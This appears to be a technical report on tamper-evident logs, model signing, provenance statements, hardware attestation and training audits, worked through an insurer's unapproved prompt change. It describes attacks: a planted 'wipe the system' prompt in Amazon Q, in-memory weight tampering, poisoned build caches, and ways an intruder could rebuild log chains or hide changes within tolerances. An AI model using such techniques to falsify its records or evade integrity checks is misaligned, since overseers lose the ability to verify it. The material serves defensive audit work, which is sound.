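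No cryptographic method can prevent deletion, so Schneier and Kelsey suggest keeping records on write-once disks or paper printouts. They cite the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase its log. The modern equivalent is cloud storage with an object lock, which prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. An intruder with permission to write there can still add false entries, but the genuine ones remain.

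Write-once storage can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* handles this by encrypting sensitive content and building the chain only from digests and decisions. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and records the redaction as a new entry. The chain can still be verified afterwards, but the digests remain, so this method suits long texts better than guessable identifiers such as policy numbers.

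Destroying keys is an alternative to clearing the content, but any keys used to derive them must be destroyed too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) derives each event's key from a key for its batch. Deleting only the event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it.

### Merkle trees

To confirm one entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs everything between that entry and the head. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that this could require an 800-megabyte trace for a log of 80 million events, compared with about 3 kilobytes for their tree-based design.

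The structure behind it is a Merkle tree, in which each digest above the bottom row covers the two digests beneath it. For the insurer's four entries it looks like this:

```
           root
          /    \
         g      h
        / \    / \
       a   b  c   d
       |   |  |   |
      e1  e2  e3  e4
```

The bottom row contains the digests of the entries. Above it, g covers a and b, h covers c and d, and the root covers g and h. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rules:

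```
digest of an entry:  H(0x00 || entry)
digest of a pair:    H(0x01 || left || right)
```

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which here consists of two digests, d and g. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h to get a root. If this matches the root the auditor already holds, the entry is in the log, unaltered and in that position. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof from a hash chain of the same length would average 16 megabytes.

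Inclusion proofs also help with privacy, because a customer disputing a claim could check that the record of her conversation was genuine without seeing anybody else's. Over two years the insurer would collect about 2.9 million small conversation records, and a proof for any one of them would take 22 digests, or 704 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier version unchanged. Suppose the insurer's log grows from four entries to seven. The new tree has the old root on its left side and a digest l, covering the three new entries, on its right. The operator sends l, and the auditor checks that H(0x01 || old root || l) equals the new root. If the operator has edited entry 3 in the meantime, no value of l will pass this check. Other sizes need more digests. For example, a log that grows from three entries to seven needs four, but the maximum for a million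 entries is 21.

Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to entries and carry them up the tree, so that an auditor can request every entry with a given label and verify that the list is complete. If the insurer labelled changes that had no approval, an auditor could get all of them without reading the rest of the log. This works only if the program that writes the log applies the labels correctly. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

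The insurer doesn't need a tree for its change records. Two years of records come to 36,500 entries, and at the speed reported for AuditWeave, an auditor could recompute the whole chain in less than half a second. Trees are more useful for very large logs, or where several parties want to check a log that none of them is allowed to read in full.

### Outside witnesses

All these proofs depend on somebody having kept an earlier root and checking the log against it. As Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can alter the entries beneath it without being detected.

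A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log and show each to a different audience. Neither audience notices, because each version is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their standard for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets website owners spot certificates wrongly issued for their sites. They leave the solution to other mechanisms and advise treating each log as a trusted third party.

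Witnesses can reduce that trust. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last root it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the proof holds. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to establish that a log only grows, but several are needed to detect an operator who keeps two versions of the log. Suppose a log has 15 witnesses and readers accept a root only with 10 signatures. Any two groups of 10 share at least five members, so the operator would need at least five witnesses to sign both versions.

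Witnesses receive only digests of the entries, so the insurer could use them without disclosing anything about its claims business. This also means they can't check whether an entry is true. Networks of witnesses are still small; transparency.dev reports 15 devices with custodians around the world, all supplied by one team.

An organisation can get some of the same benefit internally. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record the current digests of one another's logs in their own logs. If the insurer's release gateway and ticketing system did this, an intruder who rewrote the release log would also have to rewrite the ticketing log to hide the change.

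How often an organisation should publish the digest depends on how long it can accept leaving new entries unprotected. If the insurer publishes at the start of every hour, an intruder who controls its log has 50 minutes to falsify the 02:10 entry before the 03:00 publication protects it. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish after every 100 events, which at one event a second leaves a gap of less than two minutes. At the insurer's 50 changes a day, the same rule would leave a gap of two days, so an organisation with a quiet log should publish at fixed times instead. A fixed schedule also lets the outside party raise an alarm when a digest fails to arrive.

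Bindschaedler and colleagues publish digests on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that publishing digests for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower rate, hourly publication would cost about $20 a year. They recommend a blockchain only where the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone neutral, and consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The insurer could instead email each digest to its outside auditor.

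### Two tests of overhead and detection

The *AuditWeave* test covered four kinds of tampering: editing an entry, swapping two entries, deleting one and inserting a forged one. Each was tried 500 times at random on freshly built logs, and the checking program detected all 2,000 alterations. This confirms that the software works as designed, but nobody in the test rebuilt the chain after altering it, which a competent intruder would do. Deleting the last entry of a chain also leaves a valid chain, so probably none of the 500 deletions removed a last entry. Recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 for adding the event to an unprotected list in memory. Checking 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds.

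Agent Flight Recorder combines more of these measures. It links events in a hash chain, groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree, links each tree's root to the previous root and publishes the result on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten places, including the last two entries. The table shows how often each version detected the tampering.

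| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published digests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's 90% detection rate depends on which ten places were chosen for the edits. It missed only the edit to the last entry, because no later entry stores that entry's digest. A random edit would hit the last entry once in 10,000 attempts, but an intruder hiding a change made a minute ago will want to alter exactly that entry. AuditWeave would catch a careless edit there because it stores each entry's own digest as well as the previous entry's, though the intruder could replace that digest too.

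The bottom row matters most to an organisation worried about its own administrators. Someone who rebuilds the chain produces a second version of the log, and neither the chain nor the trees revealed such a version without a published digest to compare it with. Even the full system needs a copy on another machine to detect entries cut from the end after a break-in.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logging. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the software was signing a digest for publication. This overhead is negligible for the insurer's 50 changes a day. The detection tests used synthetic events and attacks that the researchers chose, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about how well the system would withstand a determined intruder.

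### Separate custody

All of these measures work better when the party being logged does not control the log, and some fail completely when it does. AI agents usually control their own logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that most agents write to a plain file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had an append-only log written by the same software.

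Careful reading often misses alterations, so it is a poor substitute for an independent record. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records of agents' work in one place and mixed the altered versions with the originals. The best-performing AI model flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

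Comparing each record with a second one worked far better. The researchers kept a separate ledger of what passed between the agent's software and the model, stored where the software couldn't write to it. A program that compared each record with the ledger, using rules fixed in advance, found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly, which suggests that a company that buys its model could use the provider's logs as a second record, if its contract allows access.

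*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and comparing the two records routinely. In its example, an agent's log is signed, chained and valid, and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, but without the gateway's log nobody would know to ask. (Events missing from every log need other methods.)

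For the insurer, separate custody means the release gateway writes the entries and the `deploy-claims` account has no access to the log storage. The staff who run releases should not administer that storage or hold the keys of other writers. This doesn't protect against an executive who can give orders to both teams, the kind of insider Banerjee and Aarne worry about. The insurer's outside auditor should therefore hold the hourly digests and a full copy of the change records, under a contract that doesn't let any one person at the insurer request their deletion.

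## Checking that the running system is the approved one

The insurer's log records that a monitoring check passed at 03:00 on 14 March. By then, version 32 of the system prompt had been live without approval for 50 minutes. A check can still pass if it only tests whether the servers respond, or if it treats the latest deployed prompt as the correct one. To detect the change, the check has to compare the running system with a reference state, which is the set of digests and settings the organisation has approved.

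### Making and checking a reference state

A release program first computes the digest of every file that shapes the system's behaviour. These include the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tool definitions and the software image, which is a packaged copy of the serving program and the libraries it needs. Short settings can go in as plain values. The program puts the results in a single list, called a manifest, and whoever has authority over releases signs it. The insurer's manifest from before the incident might look like this, with the digests shortened:

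```
reference state:   claims assistant / production, no. 57
weights:           30 files, combined digest sha256:77ab...4c02
system prompt:     v31, sha256:9c41...e07a
reply limit:       400 words
filters:           sha256:d3b8...51fe
tool definitions:  sha256:0a96...c7d4
serving image:     sha256:b25e...8830
signed by:         release approvals key
```

The digests have to come from the files that people reviewed and tested. If the program computed them from the files on the production servers, any tampering already there would become part of the reference state. The insurer also has to keep the signing key away from the `deploy-claims` account. Otherwise, whoever was behind the change of 14 March could have used the key to issue reference state 58, listing version 32, and every later check would have passed.

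The first comparison happens during loading. Each server verifies the manifest's signature, computes the digests of its own files and doesn't start if any differ from those in the manifest. An unlisted file should also prevent it from starting, because some serving programs load whatever is in the folder.

Prompts and settings can change while a server is running, so the check has to continue after loading. Computing the digest of a short prompt takes microseconds, so the insurer could do it every minute. Even an hourly check would have found at 03:00 that the prompt's digest was 52bf...19d3 instead of the manifest's 9c41...e07a. At the average rate, the assistant would have held about 140 conversations by then, compared with 36,000 by the time a customer complained.

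The check should use the text that the server sends to the model, because the server may hold a different copy from the one in the database. If the software fills in a date or a customer's name, the digest has to cover the template before those details go in.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different versions. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a single signature over a manifest of all the files.

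The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the model with its digest, and a single signature covers the whole list. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so the method works for any model format.

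A developer can sign with an ordinary secret key, but anyone who steals the key can then sign malicious models. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a model at the end of training:

1. The training job presents a token that identifies the job itself or the developer running it.
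2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The job signs the model.
4. The signature and the certificate go into a transparency log, where anyone can look for them.

The log lets a company watch for signatures made in its name, so a rogue insider can't release a model as the company's own without leaving a public entry.

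To verify a model, the user tells the checking program which signer to expect. The program confirms that the certificate belongs to that signer and that the signature fits the manifest. It then recomputes the digest of each file on disk, and the check fails if any digest does not match. The user has to specify the signer because an attacker can also get a genuine certificate in their own name.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication is still useful, because an auditor can compare the digests in the two manifests. CoSAI also recommends that users verify the model straight after download and again just before loading it from disk into memory. The safest loader computes the digest from the same bytes it places in memory. If a loader checks the file and then reopens it,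 someone can swap the file in between.

A model's size is a minor obstacle to hashing its weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte a second would take 140 seconds, and 16 cores working on separate files would take about nine seconds.

Adoption of model signing is growing from a low base. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has long let developers sign with GPG, an older tool, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did, probably because managing the keys was laborious. The OpenSSF project launched version 1.0 of its signing library in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The package page for the October release still labels the library "alpha", meaning early-stage (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes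 in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

If somebody poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the backdoored model in good faith and every check will pass.

### Provenance statements

A provenance statement is a signed record of which inputs, code and build process produced a file. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework developed at New York University. In April 2025, in-toto reached "graduated" status, the highest maturity level for projects at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025).

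Version 1.1 of in-toto's attestation framework has four layers. The innermost, the predicate, holds the claims about how someone made the file. Around it, the statement ties those claims to a particular file by its digest. An envelope carries the signature, and a bundle groups several statements together. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the fields of the second layer. Suppose the insurer compresses its supplier's model so that it runs on cheaper machines. Simplified, the statement might contain:

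```
subject:         claims-model-8bit, sha256:77ab...4c02
predicate type:  build provenance
predicate:
  builder:       insurer's release platform
  input:         supplier-model-16bit, sha256:e60d...2b97
  tool:          converter 4.2, sha256:18fc...a3d1
  parameters:    8 bits per weight
```

An auditor who finds the digest 77ab...4c02 on a server can trace it back to the supplier's signed model. A statement about a training run needs more fields. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) include the version of the training scripts, the software environment, a summary of the training settings, the type of accelerator chip, the start and end times, and the digests of the results.

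The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification recommends a format for build provenance and grades how hard the provenance is to falsify. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025).

At Level 2 of SLSA's Build Track, a hosted build platform signs the provenance, so an outsider with an impostor package cannot obtain a statement naming the real project's repository. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that none can influence another or reach the platform's signing key. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), Level 2 requires trusting every developer who can influence the build, while Level 3 requires trusting the platform.

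### The Ultralytics releases

The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which most Python programmers download libraries, began supporting such statements in November 2024. They link a file to the repository, the workflow and the exact version of the source code that produced it (PyPI, 2024). Their first major test came in December 2024, when an attacker published four malicious versions of ultralytics, a popular library for image-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how the attacker published each of the two pairs, and Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives the times.

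| Version | Published (UTC) | Route | Provenance statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | The project's own build workflow | Yes |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | The project's own build workflow | Yes |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | Upload with an old access token | None |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December | Upload with an old access token | None |

For the first two versions, the attacker had tampered with a cache, a store of files that the workflow reused from one build to the next. The workflow built the malicious code into the package and produced valid statements for it. Investigators could still tell from the statements that the code had come in through either the repository or the build, which ruled out a stolen upload password and led them to the cache.

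The attacker uploaded the other two versions using an unrevoked token that gave direct access to PyPI. The uploads had no provenance statements and no matching activity in the source repository. Anyone who expected a statement from this project could have rejected both versions immediately. The chief executive of Ultralytics suggested that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the signing system, replied that the compromised packages had valid statements and blamed the project's own build practices, according to the security firm Socket.

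Both patterns recurred in May 2026, when a malicious version of the Python library from French AI developer Mistral reached PyPI. It had no corresponding source code or workflow run, according to GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026). It stole credentials from Linux machines that imported it. Mistral (2026) traced the attack to an affected developer's device and removed the package about three hours after the upload.

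The same campaign had begun with TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, where the malicious packages carried valid provenance. The attacker poisoned a build cache, read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign 84 malicious package files through Sigstore. Short-lived credentials didn't prevent this because the attacker's code was running inside the job that held them.

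Some reports described the TanStack packages as having Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project replies that the built-in provenance of npm, the registry involved, reaches only Level 2 and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack. SLSA has an interest in that conclusion, but the way the attack worked supports it, because isolated caches would have kept the poisoned files out of the release build. Comparing ordinary records could also have exposed the attack within minutes, because both workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure and an alert could have flagged any package published by a failed run.

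A missing provenance statement is suspicious only if the project normally provides one. PyPI (2025) reports that over 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, in which the build platform authenticates with short-lived credentials, and that more than 20% of the year's uploads came this way. Most uploads still don't, so an organisation has to record which of its suppliers provide provenance and treat a missing statement from any of them as an alarm.

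### The Amazon Q release

In the Amazon Q case of July 2025, the intruder altered the source code itself, after obtaining an overly broad access token for the repository through CodeBuild, AWS's service for building software. AWS (2025) describes the technique in a bulletin. An outsider proposes a change to a public repository, and CodeBuild automatically builds the proposed code. While running, that code copies the build environment's memory and extracts the repository's access token.

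The added prompt instructed the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state", 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, the planted code ran when a user opened the extension, but a syntax error made its call to the assistant fail.

Amazon's own process built version 1.84.0, the release that carried the prompt, from Amazon's repository, so any signature or provenance statement for it would have been accurate. The release's digest would also have matched the reference state if Amazon had computed that state from the finished release. Amazon could have caught the change only by comparing the source code with what its reviewers had approved.

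SLSA's Source Track provides evidence for that comparison by recording who made a change and whether it met the project's review requirements. A release process could then refuse code that lacks this evidence. AWS also advises customers to search their repository logs for unusual activity by the credentials they gave to CodeBuild. A credential meant for fetching code and starting builds is rarely needed to write code, so such a search could have found the code inserted on 13 July. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, reports that Amazon learned of the insertion on 23 July, when outside researchers reported a problem, and released a clean version the next day.

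### Where digests break down

Many legitimate operations change a model's files, and the digests change with them.

| Operation | Effect on the digest | What an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Converting to another file format | Changes, even if every weight stays the same | A digest of the weights alone, in a fixed order |
| Compressing | Changes, because the weights themselves change | The conversion's provenance statement, or the result of repeating it |
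| Splitting across machines | Each piece has its own digest | A manifest of the pieces |
| Further training | Changes completely | Training records and new test results |

Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. If the permitted values are 0.05 apart, then 0.4137 and 0.4121 both become 0.40. Different originals can therefore produce the same compressed model, so an auditor can't tell from the compressed file alone which original it came from.

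CoSAI recommends a new signature after every such operation, to extend the record of the model's lineage. The insurer would hold the supplier's signature for the 16-bit model and its own provenance statement for the 8-bit version. An attacker could then tamper with the model most easily during the conversion, when every digest is supposed to change.

To check the conversion, the insurer can repeat it on a separate machine and compare the digests. SLSA recommends the same approach for software, with independent "rebuilders" who compile a package from its source and look for differences. This works only if the conversion gives identical output each time. Some compression methods depend on random samples of text, or on calculations that graphics chips round slightly differently between runs. The insurer can remove most of this variation by using the same sample and software version each time.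 If some remains, the insurer can accept small differences between the two results, but an attacker could then hide a change within that tolerance.

A matching weight digest doesn't guarantee matching behaviour. A compiler bug that affected Anthropic in 2025 changed model output without changing the weights. The reference state therefore needs digests of both the weights and the serving image. Weights change at every training step, so during training a reference state can cover only saved checkpoints.

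### Changes in memory

None of these checks would catch an attack like Eclypsium's, which altered only the weights in memory. A server could pass a check of its weights file at loading and every hour afterwards while giving altered answers to every user.

To detect changes to the weights after they are loaded, the serving software has to read them back from memory. Their digest may not match the one in the manifest, because serving programs often rearrange weights or convert them to another number format as they load. The software can instead compute a second digest immediately after a verified load and compare later digests with it. Weights don't change while a model answers questions, so any difference needs an explanation.

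Reading everything back at once may slow down the service, so the software can check a part at a time. A 140-gigabyte model divides into 35,000 blocks of 4 megabytes, so checking 350 blocks an hour covers the whole model in 100 hours, or just over four days. Checking every block once, in an order that an attacker can't predict, is better than picking a new random 350 each hour. The random method would have a 1% chance per hour of finding a change confined to one block, and after 100 hours it would still miss the change more than a third of the time.

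An intruder who controls the whole server can defeat this check. The altered system could keep a clean copy of the weights and compute the expected digests from it, or return digests saved earlier. An auditor can rule out saved digests by sending a fresh random number and asking for a digest that covers both the number and the weights. The altered system could still compute that digest from the clean copy, so the auditor needs a source of information that the server's software can't falsify.

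### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of what the machine loaded. A common design uses a security chip with a register that software can extend but can't set to a value of its choice. When a program loads a component with digest d, the chip updates the register R:

```
R_new = H(R_old || d)
```

This is the same calculation as in a hash chain, and the final value depends on every component and on their order. The process has five steps:

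1. When the machine starts, a small program that nobody can easily alter computes the digest of the next program, extends the register with it and hands over control.
2. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system and the serving software. The serving software then extends the register with the digests of the weights and the prompt.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old statement.
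4. The chip signs the number and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The auditor computes the value that the reference state should produce and compares the two.

If someone replaces the serving software with a version that misreports the weights, the new version's digest will be in the register before it runs. The software can't remove that digest without restarting the machine.

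The statement covers only what the programs measured. Many systems stop measuring after the operating system, so a valid statement from them contains nothing about the model. If the insurer's server fetches its prompt from a database after starting, the statement will cover the prompt only if somebody writes code to measure it on every fetch.

The register also keeps its value if the memory changes later, so an auditor who requested a statement after an attack like Eclypsium's would get the same value as before. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks access by other software on the machine, including the administrator's. This makes tampering from outside the protected memory much harder, but a flaw in the serving software could still let an attacker change the weights from within. CoSAI lists combining model signing with confidential computing as future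 work.

Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can produce false statements that pass every check, and a flaw in the chip's built-in software can have the same result. More routinely, each legitimate update changes the register's expected value, so an organisation that doesn't update its reference state will get false alarms, which staff may start to ignore.

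Build systems face the same difficulty. SLSA is drafting a Build Environment track to address the risk that an attacker compromises the build platform itself. According to the draft, users have little ability to keep validating the components of today's build platforms.

When a customer reaches a model over the internet, a valid signed statement from one machine doesn't prove that this machine answered the request. The provider can include in the statement the public key that the machine uses for encrypted connections. As long as the matching secret key stays on that machine, the customer then knows they are connected to the machine that the chip's statement describes. Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. If the insurer used its supplier's model over the internet, it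 could check its own prompt, settings and filters against the reference state, but it would have to rely on the supplier's checks for the weights.

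## Recording training so that tampering can be found

A reference state works for a deployed model because its weights stay the same, but during training the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this leaves no stable reference to compare with, and they consider integrity much harder to verify during training than afterwards. For example, nobody can approve the digest for step 40,000 in advance, because its value is unknown until training reaches that step.

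What an organisation can approve is the procedure. Each training step takes the current state of the run, S, and a batch of examples, x, and computes the next state by a fixed rule T:

```
S_i = T(S_{i-1}, x_i)
```

An auditor who has the earlier state, the batch and the same software can repeat the training step and compare the result with the recorded one.

### What to record during a run

The state S includes more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing a company that fine-tunes models (trains them further) for its clients. Each checkpoint holds the weights being trained, two running averages that the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) keeps for each of them, the step counter, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place reached in the data. The weights alone aren't enough,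 because a re-run that starts from them can diverge from the original run even if nobody has tampered with it.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Data order, batch by batch | Feed in the same examples again; find the steps that used a suspect document |
| Random seeds and generator state | Repeat the shuffling and any other random choices |
| Digests of the training code and every library | Run the same software; find a machine on which a file differs |
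| Settings, and every change to them | Tell an approved adjustment from an unexplained one |
| Chip type, driver versions, division of work between machines | Set up a re-run whose arithmetic will match |
| Loss (the model's error) at each step | Find the steps where training went off course |
| Digest of each checkpoint | Confirm that a stored file is the one the run saved; compare it with a re-run |
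| Every stop, restart and manual intervention | See where a person could have changed the state between two steps |

Leaving one item out of a training record can let a specific kind of tampering go undetected. Xia and colleagues removed items one at a time from the records used by one of their checking programs. Without the identifier that covers the base model, somebody could swap in a different base model. The trainer could use undeclared data if the batch digests were missing, and a forged checkpoint could pass at the end of the run if the checkpoint digest was missing.

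The training log should have a separate entry for each restart. Long runs often stop because machines fail or engineers want to change something, and the checkpoint file then sits in storage until somebody resumes the run. The software should compute the file's digest when it saves the checkpoint and again when it loads it. Comparing the two digests catches a swapped checkpoint without re-running any of the training.

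Loss is the easiest of these records to keep, and most teams already log it. Banerjee and Aarne expect it to expose crude attacks on the weights, such as adding random noise, which makes the loss rise sharply above the logged curve. But loss also jumps for reasons other than tampering. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger may hardly change the loss, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the run.

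### Digests in place of weights

The fullest trail that Banerjee and Aarne consider would store the weights before and after every training step, along with the gradients (the computed adjustments), the optimizer's state, the settings, the loss, the seeds and the data. They expect storage to be a major bottleneck, and a simple calculation supports this. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. If the optimizer also keeps two 4-byte averages for every weight, the weights and averages together take up 10 terabytes a step, or an exabyte for the run.

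A 32-byte digest at each of the 100,000 steps takes 3.2 megabytes in total, which would fit in an email.

Digests can't be turned back into weights, though, so an auditor who has only digests has no state from which to start a re-run. A sensible compromise is to keep a digest of every step and the complete state at every thousandth step, which makes 100 checkpoints, or one petabyte. To check any step, the auditor loads the checkpoint before it and repeats at most 1,000 steps, or 1% of the run.

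Digests alone have other limits too. If somebody tampers with step 40,000, the software computes a digest of the tampered state, and that digest looks like any other. When two digests differ, an auditor can't tell from them whether one weight differs in its last decimal place or the whole model has been replaced. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes software for models that learn by acting in a simulated environment. The software puts every training event into a hash chain and can also replay the environment to confirm that each recorded event could have happened. According to the paper, that replay still doesn't certify the original training process, the configuration of the training software or the state of the optimizer. To check those, somebody has to repeat the training calculation itself.

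### Re-running a segment

The procedure that Xia and colleagues use has five stages, and their order matters:

1. The trainer and the client agree on the base model, the data and the settings, and record digests of them.
2. The trainer runs the job, recording a digest at each step and saving the complete state at regular intervals.
3. The trainer seals the record by handing over a digest that covers all of it.
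4. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to check, at random.
5. The trainer supplies the saved state and the batches for those steps. The auditor confirms their digests, repeats the calculation and compares the result at every step.

If the draw came before the seal, a dishonest trainer could do the selected steps properly and invent the rest.

To test this, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three faults. They falsified the reported loss at step 19, falsified the reported size of the update at step 35, and skipped an update at step 51. A random draw of ten steps happened to include step 35. The weights had not changed at that step according to the record, but they did change in the re-run, so the checking program rejected the training run. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.

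The audit took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that training took, even though it stopped early. It took this long because checking one step can mean repeating several earlier ones.

Checking a random sample of steps is also a poor way to find a single alteration. In a run of 200 steps, a random sample of ten has a 5% chance of including one particular tampered step, and a 41% chance of including at least one of ten tampered steps. Re-running later steps won't reveal an alteration that the sample missed, because the software computes every later step correctly from the altered state, and a re-run from a later checkpoint will therefore match the record.

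An auditor can improve the odds of finding some kinds of tampering by first checking steps where the loss or the size of the update was unusual. Xia and colleagues tested this on 200-step runs with five altered steps each. Where they had quadrupled the learning rate, the most unusual 15% of steps included three of the five alterations in every run. Where they had skipped updates, it included none in two runs and one in the third. For a 90% chance of finding at least one altered step, the auditor needed 19 checks for the learning-rate changes, compared with 74 when checking at random. For the skipped updates, the method needed 92 checks in two of the three runs, which is worse than checking at random. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

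An organisation that suspects its own staff or an intruder has better clues than an outside client. It can start with the segments around restarts, unexplained changes to settings and unexpected logins.

An auditor can repeat every step of a small job, so the sampling problem does not arise. At the speed Xia and colleagues report, a 300-step fine-tuning run on a 7-billion-weight model takes about 17 minutes. If the insurer fine-tuned its claims model in this way, a second team could repeat the whole job on a separate machine before release and compare the final digests.

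### When honest machines disagree

All of this assumes that an honest re-run gives the same digest, but often it doesn't, because computers round after each calculation and so the order of the calculations affects the answer. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

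Graphics chips (GPUs) split each large sum among thousands of small processors, and different types of GPU split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software version, the same random seed and the settings meant to make results repeatable. Runs on the same type of GPU matched, but runs on different types diverged and produced different models. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that results can differ even on the same hardware if the chip schedules the work in a different order.

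A mismatch may therefore result from tampering or from something harmless, and the digests can't show which. Srivastava and colleagues reject the idea of allowing small differences, because other researchers have shown that attackers can forge training records that stay within the tolerance.

Xia and colleagues prevent the differences by using the same type of GPU and the same software for the re-run, and by switching on settings that fix the order of calculation. They repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every one matched to the last bit. These measures made training the 7-billion-weight model take 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the training texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from fixing the order of calculation, and computing and recording the digests added less than 1%. But these were fine-tuning runs that changed only a small set of added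 weights, so the digests covered far less data than they would in full training.

A re-run on a different type of GPU needs another method. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate with extra digits and round the result of each layer back to normal precision, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs. Two GPUs can still get results on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 0.4999 and 0.5001 when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and in doubtful cases the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 such corrections per step, and the final weights matched exactly across the three GPU types tested. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The two models tested were tiny by current standards, with 23 million and 117 million weights.

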